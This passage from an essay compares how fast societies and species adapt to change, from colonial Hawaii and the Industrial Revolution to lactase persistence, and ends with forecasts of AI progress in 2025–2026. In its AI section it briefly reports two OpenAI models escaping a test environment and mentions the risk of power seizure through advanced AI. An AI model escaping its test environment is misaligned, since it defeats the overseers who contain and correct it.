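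Native Hawaiians then lost land and political power. From 1848 the kingdom turned land that chiefs and commoners had held by custom into private property, and commoners received less than 1 per cent of it. Sugar planters acquired much of the rest and brought in workers from abroad. Native Hawaiians made up 91 per cent of the islands' inhabitants in 1872 and 36 per cent in 1896. In 1893 a group of mostly American and European businessmen overthrew the queen while American marines stood by, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898.

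NPR Illinois (2015) reports that the number of Native Hawaiians fell to just under 24,000 in the 1920 census. That census counted people of mixed ancestry separately, so the figure exaggerates the decline from 1896, when the count was 39,504 with mixed ancestry included. Hawaiians survived as a people, and their population has since recovered strongly. But the generations who lived between Cook's arrival and annexation experienced a discontinuity, because the change killed them faster than they could adjust to it.

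### Who is left to tell the story

Any history of adaptation has a selection problem, because survivors tell it. In 1872 there were at most a quarter as many Native Hawaiians to describe the past century as there had been when Cook arrived. Fukuzawa could look back on two lives because he survived into the second, and he prospered in it. Celarent counts him among the 500 wealthiest residents of Tokyo in 1890. The men who died in Satsuma in 1877 could not leave accounts of adapting to the loss of their stipends.

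Writers also choose Japan as their example because it succeeded. Juhász and colleagues compared exports from 37 countries and colonies between 1880 and 1910, and Japan's shift towards manufacturing was the largest. Japan shows that a people can absorb a great deal of change within one lifetime, but not how often that happens. To judge that, we would need a list of every society that met a much more powerful one, including those that no longer exist and those that left no written records.

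The same problem affects the claim that forty generations lived through a thousand years of progress without a break. Everyone alive today descends from people who adapted well enough to have children. Even if each great change had destroyed one in ten peoples, the descendants of the rest could still truthfully say that their ancestors had always managed.

### How fast institutions and opinions can move

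The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that tools and machines usually change first, and that the laws, customs and family arrangements that go with them fit badly until they catch up. His best example was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but an injured worker still had to sue the employer and prove negligence under rules made for small workshops. States began to pass effective compensation laws only around 1910. For those forty years, injured workers and their families bore most of the cost of accidents.

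Institutions that always fit the technology of forty years ago work like the moving baseline for weather, but with a much longer delay. If technology grows exponentially, its level stays a fixed multiple of the level those institutions suit, 2.2 times if it grows 2 per cent a year and sixteen times if it doubles every decade. If growth is hyperbolic, the multiple rises from 1.4 a century before the singularity to 2 at forty years before and 5 at ten. Such institutions can therefore keep up with exponential growth indefinitely, though perhaps badly, but they fall further and further behind hyperbolic growth.

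Meiji Japan doesn't fit Ogburn's order of events. Its government had reformed taxes, schools, courts, banks and the army by 1875, years before most of the country's factories existed. It could do this because other countries had already tried such institutions, and Japanese officials could study them there. Forty years is a plausible delay for a society that has to invent its own solution, but one determined to copy from others may need less than ten. The lag is also hard to measure because someone has to decide when the old law stopped fitting, which is usually clearer afterwards.

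Cultures change by a slower route as well. If few adults change their minds, a new outlook spreads only as the young grow up with it and the old die. The demographer Norman Ryder called this "demographic metabolism" in 1965. If adult life runs from twenty to eighty and generations are of equal size, then

share of adults replaced = years passed ÷ 60

That is 1.7 per cent a year, so half of all adults are new after thirty years. In the nineteenth century adults died younger, and half would have been new after about twenty. At the 1.7 per cent rate, if 20 per cent of the old generation and 80 per cent of the young accept an idea, support among all adults rises by only one percentage point a year.

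Literacy in Japan spread largely as younger generations with schooling replaced older ones. Conscripts in 1909 had excellent literacy results, but this did not mean that older men could read. A man of fifty that year had already been thirteen when schooling became compulsory.

Replacement limits the pace of change only where adults keep their views, and sometimes they don't. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021. Replacement could have added at most 42 points, if every adult who died had been opposed and every new adult in favour. The actual rise was 43, so many adults must have changed their minds. But changing an opinion about other people's marriages is probably easier than learning a new trade at fifty. If a technology transforms work within ten years, five-sixths of the adults who have to deal with it grew up without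 it.

### Engels' pause

No foreign fleet forced change on Britain, and its growth during the early Industrial Revolution was slow enough for leading economists to overlook. But average growth can be smooth while many people lose ground, and the economic historian Robert Allen argues that this happened in Britain for decades. In *Engels' pause* (2009), he named the period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers.

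| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions were spreading, real wages did not rise. A worker who started at fifteen in 1800 was forty-five by 1830. In Allen's explanation, the new machines increased the demand for capital, so profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Factory owners saved and invested much of this money. Once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages began to grow in step with output. Allen's *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021) adds that wages also became more unequal between 1770 and 1840, so some workers did considerably worse than the average. Japan followed a similar course later in the century.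 Broadberry and colleagues find that its success as an exporter depended partly on holding wages down.

Economic historians disagree about the British figures. Gregory Clark believes that wages rose faster, and output more slowly, than in the series Allen uses. If he is right, workers gained more from industrialisation than owners did. Allen finds neither revision convincing.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, takes a position between the two. Crafts agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than their output, but finds that their share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true because workers do not buy the same things they make. If food became 30 per cent more expensive relative to cloth, a wage that bought 46 per cent more cloth would buy only 12 per cent more food. On this account, the pause in living standards was real,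 but a shift of income from workers to owners did not cause it.

Bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept food expensive in these years. Allen regards them as incidental because his model produces the pause without them. If they mattered more than he thinks, part of the workers' loss came from war and politics rather than machinery. Machinery certainly contributed to the handloom weavers' loss, and their pay per piece of cloth fell by more than half between 1805 and 1830.

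## Species: how fast evolution can follow a changing environment

A weaver can learn another trade and a government can copy a foreign law, but individuals can't change the genes they were born with, so species adapt by selection. Individuals differ slightly and pass some of these differences on to their offspring. Those whose inherited traits suit the conditions leave more surviving offspring, so helpful traits become more common over the generations. A rare trait usually needs a great many generations to become common.

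### Milk

All mammals produce the enzyme lactase in infancy. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that lactase splits lactose, the sugar in milk, into two simpler sugars that the gut can absorb. Most people lose the ability to produce lactase in early childhood. The rest still produce it as adults, a trait geneticists call lactase persistence. In Europeans, the trait comes from a change to one letter of DNA near the lactase gene, and inheriting that change from one parent is enough.

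Europeans used milk for thousands of years before many of them could digest it properly. For *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), Richard Evershed and colleagues analysed around 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 sites, and found that milk use was widespread from the time of the first farmers. But the genetic variant that lets adults digest the sugar in milk was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe, according to *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (2009), by Itan, Powell and colleagues. *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe*, by Burger and colleagues, reports a frequency of only 7.1 per cent among the dead from a battle fought around 1200 BC in the Tollense valley in northern Germany. By about AD 1200 the figure in a German sample was 72 per cent, about the same as in Germany today,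 according to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*.

Burger and colleagues estimate the advantage at 6 per cent per generation over the last 3,000 years. Roughly, people with the trait left 106 surviving children for every 100 that the same number of people without it left. Then

odds after n generations = odds at the start × 1.06ⁿ

where the odds are the share of people with the trait divided by the share without it. Going from 7.1 to 72 per cent raises the odds 34-fold, which takes about sixty generations, or 1,500 to 1,800 years. The medieval Germans lived some 2,400 years after the battle, so there was time to spare. (The formula ignores the fact that everyone has two copies of the gene, but allowing for it changes the answer by less than ten generations.)

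The timing is less certain than this suggests. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) find in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* that selection on the variant in Europe was strong until about 100 generations ago and then faded. The men at Tollense died at roughly that time, and the variant was still rare among them. Migration from places where the variant was already common might explain part of its later rise.

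Researchers also disagree about why the trait was so valuable. Evershed and colleagues found that the amount of milk people used did not explain when and where it spread, while signs of famine and disease explained it better. Undigested lactose gives a healthy adult cramps and diarrhoea at worst. But diarrhoea can kill someone who is already starving or infected, so people without the variant would have been more likely to die before or during their reproductive years, as the University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe* explains. Curtis (2023) objects in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection* that most people without the trait can drink milk freely, and thinks the benefit may have been the extra calories from lactose. *Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence* (Gerbault,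 Moret and colleagues, 2009) tests an older theory that milk supplied calcium in northern countries with too little sun for people to make enough vitamin D.

Evershed and Curtis disagree less than they seem to, since extra calories would also matter most in a famine. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, a study of more than 1,600 ancient genomes, complicates both explanations. It detected selection near the lactase gene that began thousands of years before the persistence variant appeared, so something else in that stretch of DNA may have been useful too.

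*Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy but mostly lack lactase persistence. Yogurt and cheese contain less lactose than fresh milk, and anyone can learn to make them from a neighbour.

### Has human evolution sped up?

Natural selection might be able to keep up with technological change if evolution has accelerated too. *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), by the anthropologist John Hawks and four colleagues, argued that it had accelerated greatly during the last 40,000 years. Mattmiller (2007) reported Hawks's estimate that selection over the past 5,000 years had been roughly 100 times as fast as in any other period of human evolution.

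Hawks and colleagues estimated the ages of genetic variants from the DNA of living people. A variant that spreads quickly carries a long stretch of neighbouring DNA with it. Each generation shuffles the DNA and shortens that stretch, so its length shows roughly how old the variant is. The researchers found too many young variants for a constant rate of selection to explain. If selection had always been that fast, humans and chimpanzees would differ by implausibly many helpful changes.

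Their explanation was population growth, because more people means more mutations for selection to work on. Kremer's theory starts with a similar step, in which more people means more inventions. But population size has little effect on how fast each helpful variant spreads. With an advantage of 1 per cent instead of 6, the rise from 7.1 to 72 per cent would take about 350 generations, or nearly 9,000 years.

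The method also has a weakness that recalls Schmidhuber's memory hypothesis. Recent selection leaves clearer traces in living people's DNA than ancient selection does, so counting traces can make selection seem to have accelerated when it had not. In *The Role of Geography in Human Adaptation*, Graham Coop and colleagues argued that strong selection had rarely carried a variant from low frequency to nearly everyone during the past 70,000 years. They thought other studies might have substantially overestimated how many variants selection had carried partway, since even extreme genetic patterns can arise without selection.

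Ancient DNA avoids this problem because researchers can count how often a variant appears in people who lived at known dates. In the largest study so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly made a variant steadily more or less common, compared with 21 in the best earlier count. With a looser threshold, they projected more than 3,800.

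Colbran and colleagues searched more widely, using 7,244 ancient and present-day people from five regions of the world, and found only 31: 24 in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in Africa or South Asia. They attribute the difference from other European studies mainly to how strict each study was. The zeros for Africa and South Asia mean little, because the team had few ancient samples from those regions and little chance of detecting anything there.

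Even thousands of selected variants account for only a small part of genetic change. Simon and Coop (2024), in *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift*, attribute most of the change in ancient Europeans to migration and mixing, and much of the rest to chance. Akbari and colleagues agree, and estimate that steady selection accounts for about 2 per cent.

Akbari and colleagues noticed that if so many variants had been under constant selection for tens of thousands of years, different populations should by now have many completely different variants, but they have only a handful. Either selection became more intense after farming began, or it often changed direction. There is evidence for both. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on variants linked to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. And a variant that makes people vulnerable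 to tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 per cent.

Hawks and colleagues were probably right that human evolution sped up in some respects, at least around Europe, but ancient DNA has not confirmed anything like a hundredfold increase. Even this faster evolution is very slow compared with technology. In the seven generations since 1820, a variant with the same 6 per cent advantage as lactase persistence would have spread from 7 per cent of people to 10 per cent.

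### Following a target that moves

Milk stayed the same while Europeans adapted to it. Adapting is harder when conditions keep changing in one direction. In the 1990s the biologists Michael Lynch, Russell Lande and Reinhard Bürger used a moving-optimum model to work out how fast a population can follow such change. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews the model.

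Take birds that need to lay their eggs in time for the spring caterpillars. Laying dates vary, and some of the variation is inherited. As springs get warmer, the best date moves earlier by an amount k each generation, measured in standard deviations of laying date (a standard deviation being the typical distance of a bird from the average). At first the birds hardly respond, because they are still close to the best date. As they fall behind, late layers lose more chicks and selection gets stronger:

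progress per generation = (G / V) × lag

Here G is the inherited part of the variation, and V is larger the more a bird can miss the best date without losing many chicks. Eventually the birds progress as fast as the target moves. From then on they follow it at a constant distance:

lag = k × V / G

This lag has a price. If each parent leaves R surviving offspring when the average bird lays on the best date, then

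surviving offspring per parent = R × e^(−lag² / 2V)

When the result drops below 1, the population shrinks. Solving for the lag at which that happens, and then for k, gives the critical rate:

k_c = (G / V) × √(2V × ln R)

In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) print the formula without the first 2, which lowers the limit by about 30 per cent.

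If G is 0.2, V is 10 and R is 1.5, the critical rate is 0.02 × √(20 × 0.405), or 0.057 standard deviations per generation.

| Shift of the best date per generation | Constant lag | Surviving offspring per parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.43 |
| 0.04 | 2.0 | 1.23 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| 0.057 | 2.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.08 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

A population that could last indefinitely with the climate warming at a rate of 0.05 dies out at 0.057, which is only slightly faster. A smooth change in the environment can therefore have an abrupt outcome, because a population can evolve only so fast.

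The collapse can also come late. If the best date starts moving by 0.08 standard deviations per generation, birds that were well adapted at the start take about sixty generations to fall 2.85 standard deviations behind. Until then each generation replaces itself, and anyone watching would see the birds laying earlier and conclude that they were adapting. After that the population shrinks, and by the end it is halving in less than two generations. Kopp and Matuszewski add that a shrinking population loses genetic variation, which slows its adaptation further.

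This matters for the argument from standpoint, which relies on forty generations having coped. In the model, a population can cope for sixty generations with a rate of change that eventually drives it extinct. The example also assumes a constant speed. If the target kept accelerating without end, every population would eventually cross its limit.

Evolution seems able to follow only slow environmental change. Bürger and Lynch put the limit at about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation and thought it might be as low as a hundredth. Pagel and colleagues simulated 120,000 populations, with traits and selection pressures drawn from studies of wild species, and estimated a limit of 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation. Only about 5 per cent of the populations survived indefinitely. The median population lasted 141 generations, or 47 if a population was counted as lost once half of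 it died in a single generation.

Breeders have done much better. Fruit flies in one experiment changed by about a fifth of a standard deviation per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But the experimenters restored the flies' numbers after each round of selection, and wild populations don't get that help.

### Monkeyflowers in a drought

A population that has begun to shrink can sometimes avoid extinction by evolving, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) describes the U-shaped curve that the population's size then follows. It falls while most individuals are badly adapted and recovers as the better-adapted ones multiply.

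The scarlet monkeyflower, a wild plant of California and Oregon, faced California's most extreme four-year drought in more than 10,000 years between 2012 and 2015. Daniel Anstett and colleagues had been surveying the plant for two years when the drought began. *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, a preprint of their study that *Science* published in 2026, reports that 15 of 19 populations were on course to decline during the drought. Afterwards, 14 of the 19 were growing, while three had disappeared from the survey sites.

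The researchers had also sequenced DNA from 55 populations to find variants typical of hot, dry places, and tracked such variants year by year in 11 populations. The populations where these variants spread fastest during the drought generally recovered best. Differences in the speed of evolution accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in recovery. The weather after the drought did not predict which populations recovered, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the plants were just responding to rain.

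The evidence comes from only 11 populations, and the drought variants spread clearly more than chance would allow in just three of them. UBC's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026) quotes Amy Angert, the botanist who led the work, on the worry that adapting to climate change is like "running on a treadmill that continues to speed up". Angert thinks monkeyflowers can keep pace, but doubts that long-lived trees such as Douglas firs will.

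The drought also ended. A population that falls behind a sudden change can catch up if the new conditions stabilize or ease. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that if conditions keep changing, a population that has fallen too far behind cannot catch up.

### Adjusting without genes

Humans should be poor at keeping up with a steadily changing environment, because a human generation lasts 25 years or more. At 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, a change of one standard deviation would take 600 to 1,250 years. *Darwin in Mind* describes how evolutionary psychologists concluded that genetic change was too slow to keep up with technology, and that the human mind is still partly adapted to the Stone Age. The recent genetic findings weaken the idea that human evolution stopped after farming began, but nobody has found it happening as fast as the changes of the past two centuries.

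People have mostly escaped the limit because culture adjusts faster than genes. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, extended the moving-optimum model to individuals that can adjust within their own lives. If great tits lay earlier simply because the spring is warm, selection only has to make up the rest of the distance:

critical rate with adjustment = critical rate without it ÷ share of the change that individuals do not cover

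If individuals can adjust to nine-tenths of an environmental change themselves, the population can survive change ten times as fast as it could through evolution alone. Pagel and colleagues cite estimates that great tits could withstand warming of only 0.028 °C a year through genetic change alone, but almost 0.5 °C a year if they also adjust their laying dates. They distrust the larger figure because it assumes that this flexibility has no drawbacks and works just as well in extreme conditions.

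Culture has a further advantage over a bird's flexibility, because people can pass on a solution to anyone, including those who could never have invented it. Air conditioning made hot days far less deadly within decades, and Japan rebuilt its institutions within a generation. In Chevin and colleagues' model, such adjustment also weakens selection, so genes change less. Herders who live on yogurt have less need for lactase persistence, as long as they keep making yogurt.

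Culture can also adapt too slowly. In Hawaii after 1778, neither culture nor genes changed fast enough to protect people from the new diseases.

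## Artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman expects people to adapt to AI however fast it improves, largely for the reasons given in the argument from standpoint. He explained why in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay he published on his blog in June 2025. He began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and added that so far it was much less weird than one would expect.

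Altman's main evidence is how quickly people stop being impressed. They marvel that a program can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes" (the minimum everybody takes for granted), he writes. He expects this to continue, because progress follows an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He says whole classes of jobs will disappear, but people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are playing games to amuse ourselves. Altman hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt they will feel important to the people who do them.

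| Altman's claim | Support | Evidence or forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| People have got used to AI after an initial shock | His impression of users | Evidence, but informal |
| Progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind | The shape of exponential curves | True of a fast exponential; a forecast that AI will stay on one |
| People can adapt to almost anything | New jobs after the Industrial Revolution | Evidence about the past; a forecast about AI |
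| A farmer from a thousand years ago would find today's jobs fake | A thought experiment | Neither |
| Living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable" | All of the above | Forecast |

The claim about the curve has an exact form. If something grows by a factor m over each period, then

change over the next period ÷ change over the last period = m

An economy growing at 3 per cent a year grows by about 34 per cent in a decade, so the next decade brings about a third more change than the last, and the curve looks much the same in both directions. Something that grows tenfold every year will change ten times as much next year as it did last year. Altman's description therefore fits any fast exponential, seen from any point on it. This is Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near.

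But Altman's own forecasts don't fit a single exponential. He thinks AI may let researchers do a decade of work in a year, or even a month. An exponential grows by the same percentage every year, so getting ten years' growth in one would require a much steeper curve.

By July 2026, Sam Altman had told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk wrote much the same on X after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group replied that in a singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The escaped models had been working on a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

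It is hard to say which kind of singularity Altman means. No quantity has become infinite, and he expects daily life to go on. At most he means a mild failure of prediction, since he finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035 but still publishes dated forecasts. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the singularity is gradual, people could take each new capability as another sign that it has arrived, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

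### Used to it, or too busy to look

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputed nearly every step of the essay. He doubts that people are used to AI. He thinks busy people pick up a few easy uses, take those for granted and don't notice how much they haven't tried. He includes himself, because he had not found time to work out everything the newest models could do. If he is right, people were calm in 2025 because little of the technology had reached them, and we can't infer much from that about how they will react to the rest.

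He also rejects the argument that things have been less weird than expected. Altman wrote that people were close to building superintelligence, but Mowshowitz replies, "What makes the world look weird is actually building it". Altman's prediction that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes doesn't reassure him either, because people did both in 1000 BC, and by that standard nothing since then has made much difference.

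The more serious disagreement is about adaptation. Mowshowitz compares some changes to decapitation, because nobody can adapt to something that kills them. He argues that people also can't adapt enough to compete with something far more capable than they are. After earlier inventions, people moved on to work that machines couldn't do, but a sufficiently capable AI could do the new jobs as well. His example is chess, where a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone for a while, until the human no longer added anything.

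Chess also gives Altman some support. People still play it and watch each other play, which fits his remark that we care about other people and not very much about machines. But chess is a game, and nobody now needs a human to find the best move. If people worked only where customers insisted on a human, the economy would change much more than it did after the Industrial Revolution, and even that change was hard on the handloom weavers.

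Mowshowitz thinks that the farmer, once someone had explained the modern world, would sort real jobs from fake ones much as a farmer does today. They would recognise many modern jobs as luxuries, like the jobs at their own king's court. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison, because a farmer can understand work that is far removed from growing food.

Altman also has an interest in keeping people calm. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis reads the essay as an answer to warnings of mass unemployment from Dario Amodei, head of rival company Anthropic, and to a Pew survey in which 17 per cent of Americans and 56 per cent of experts viewed AI positively. Pethokoukis has some sympathy with the gentle view, because important technologies have usually been slow to raise productivity. In June 2025 he found no sign of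 imminent upheaval in economic data, business adoption or financial markets.

### A century in a decade

In March 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925.

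The first non-stop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

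MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would not speed up along with technology. Elections, court cases and childhoods would also take as long as they do now. If all of these sped up tenfold too, along with thought and conversation, then history would run exactly as before and nobody in it would notice. To show the difference, they suggest imagining the same century of inventions at its normal speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Measuring time in doublings does not account for the parts of human life that don't speed up.

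They expect such a decade because AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI models become about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and that the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these would increase the amount of research AI could do 25-fold each year. The table shows what this would mean around the year in which AI research effort equals human research effort, with human effort fixed at 100.

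| | AI effort | Total effort | Rise over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 0.16 | 100.16 | 0.15% |
| One year before | 4 | 104 | 3.8% |
| Year of equality | 100 | 200 | 92% |
| One year after | 2,500 | 2,600 | 1,200% |

Two years before equality, AI would make almost no difference to research, and anyone judging by results would think the excitement was overblown. So we would expect the calm that Altman describes both shortly before a sharp acceleration and if none were coming.

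The calculation assumes that the trends continue to equality and beyond. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop the growth. More research effort also doesn't translate directly into more progress. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up much less.

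### Whose consent a technology needs

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that people and institutions are slow, but conclude in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change, however quickly the technology improves. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

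Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the need to protect patients. The researchers ask whether testing could become faster too, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform.

There is already some evidence of such bottlenecks. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, and they reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

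If Kapoor and colleagues are right, their work adds to the argument from standpoint a missing reason why fast technical progress should reach people gradually. A hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures can't experience ten years of change in a month.

How far this protects people depends on whose consent a technology needs. A new drug needs the consent of regulators, doctors and patients, any of whom can slow it down. The atomic bomb, by contrast, affected the people of Hiroshima without their consent. Many of the dangers that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse could also affect people without their consent, including new weapons and a seizure of power by whoever controls the best AI. AI research also needs few people's consent, because a company can reorganise its own laboratory without waiting for anyone else.

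### How fast AI is improving

OpenAI tracks how much of its research AI agents can do. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those involving writing code to run finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The overall success rate doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Part of the rise could also come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

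Pretraining loss is a more basic measure. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then fitted two straight lines to the losses of models released since 2022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in five months as it previously did in three years.

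In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then two years of ordinary human research produced results all at once. In that case, the earlier rate is too low to be a fair baseline and the later one is too high to last. If the new rate held until November, the average fall since late 2022 was about 0.047 a year, twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the later one.

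Tests of what finished models can do show an earlier and smaller change. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of about forty tests into one score, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates its acceleration to April 2024. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, calculates how quickly that length has grown and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

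| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls by 0.022 a year | Falls by 0.156 a year from February 2026 |
| Best score on Epoch's index | – | Almost twice the earlier pace from April 2024 |
| Length of task completed half the time | Doubles every 7.6 months before 2024 | Doubles every 3.6 months by early 2026 |

Loss and test scores can diverge because loss covers only the first stage of training. Models learn to write code and solve scientific problems in a second stage, as Jared Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since offered another explanation as a hypothesis, that some models make better use of a longer answer than others.

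None of these measures has produced a date at which anything becomes infinite. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a hyperbolic one, to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, but a pair of straight lines predicted those three best. The steeper line was for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

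The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company's pace was otherwise fairly steady. On a chart of the best model from any company, these two speedups can look like repeated acceleration. They resemble Hanson's separate jumps more than von Foerster's curve, although a few years of data can't rule out a hyperbola.

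### What forecasters expected

In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd asked, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Revenue at the leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating, but he attributed this to Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

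By November Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought had concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He therefore expected AI to take over all of that research sooner than he had thought.

Davidson's surprise is only one person's, but it doesn't fit "vertical ahead, flat behind". If the future always looked vertical, forecasters would regularly expect too much, as believers in the end of the world did for centuries. Davidson expected a gentler slope than he found. People inside the companies did see a vertical slope ahead. In spring 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reported that he also promised big leaps ahead. This matches Altman's picture exactly, and the chief scientist was right, at least on the loss figures.

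Altman's forecasts for specific years have held up too. He expected AI in 2026 to "figure out novel insights". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 458*, the text of his May 2026 lecture at Oxford, that AI had already co-authored new mathematical proofs in 2025.

### What it has felt like

Machines passing the Turing test is a good example of a wonder becoming routine. In the popular version of the test, a computer has to pass for a human in conversation. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that people had talked about this milestone for decades, and that not much about the world changed when machines reached it. People at OpenAI found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going."

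Programmers had a different experience a few months later. In January the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that two models from the previous November felt like an inflection point. Each was only slightly better than its predecessor, he wrote, but the improvement took them over "an invisible capability line", and many much harder programming problems suddenly became solvable. Kurzweil had said that smooth progress could cross an important threshold in this way.

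Clark was away at the time, on paternity leave from Anthropic that began in November 2025. When he returned about three months later, in late February, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing AI systems that wrote it for them. He had used the new model at home and knew it was good, but had not guessed how much it had changed the company. This is the thousand-year comparison on a small scale, because Clark had skipped the interval and saw a leap, while his colleagues had gone through the change in steps.

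The people who stayed did not find it entirely smooth either. Clark says work at Anthropic now changes radically every three or four months, so some people change roles several times a year. He asked his audience to "tell me how the world stays normal", and said he was struggling to get his mind right "with living through the singularity". Much like Fukuzawa, who felt he had lived two lives, Clark was adapting quickly but still felt a break.

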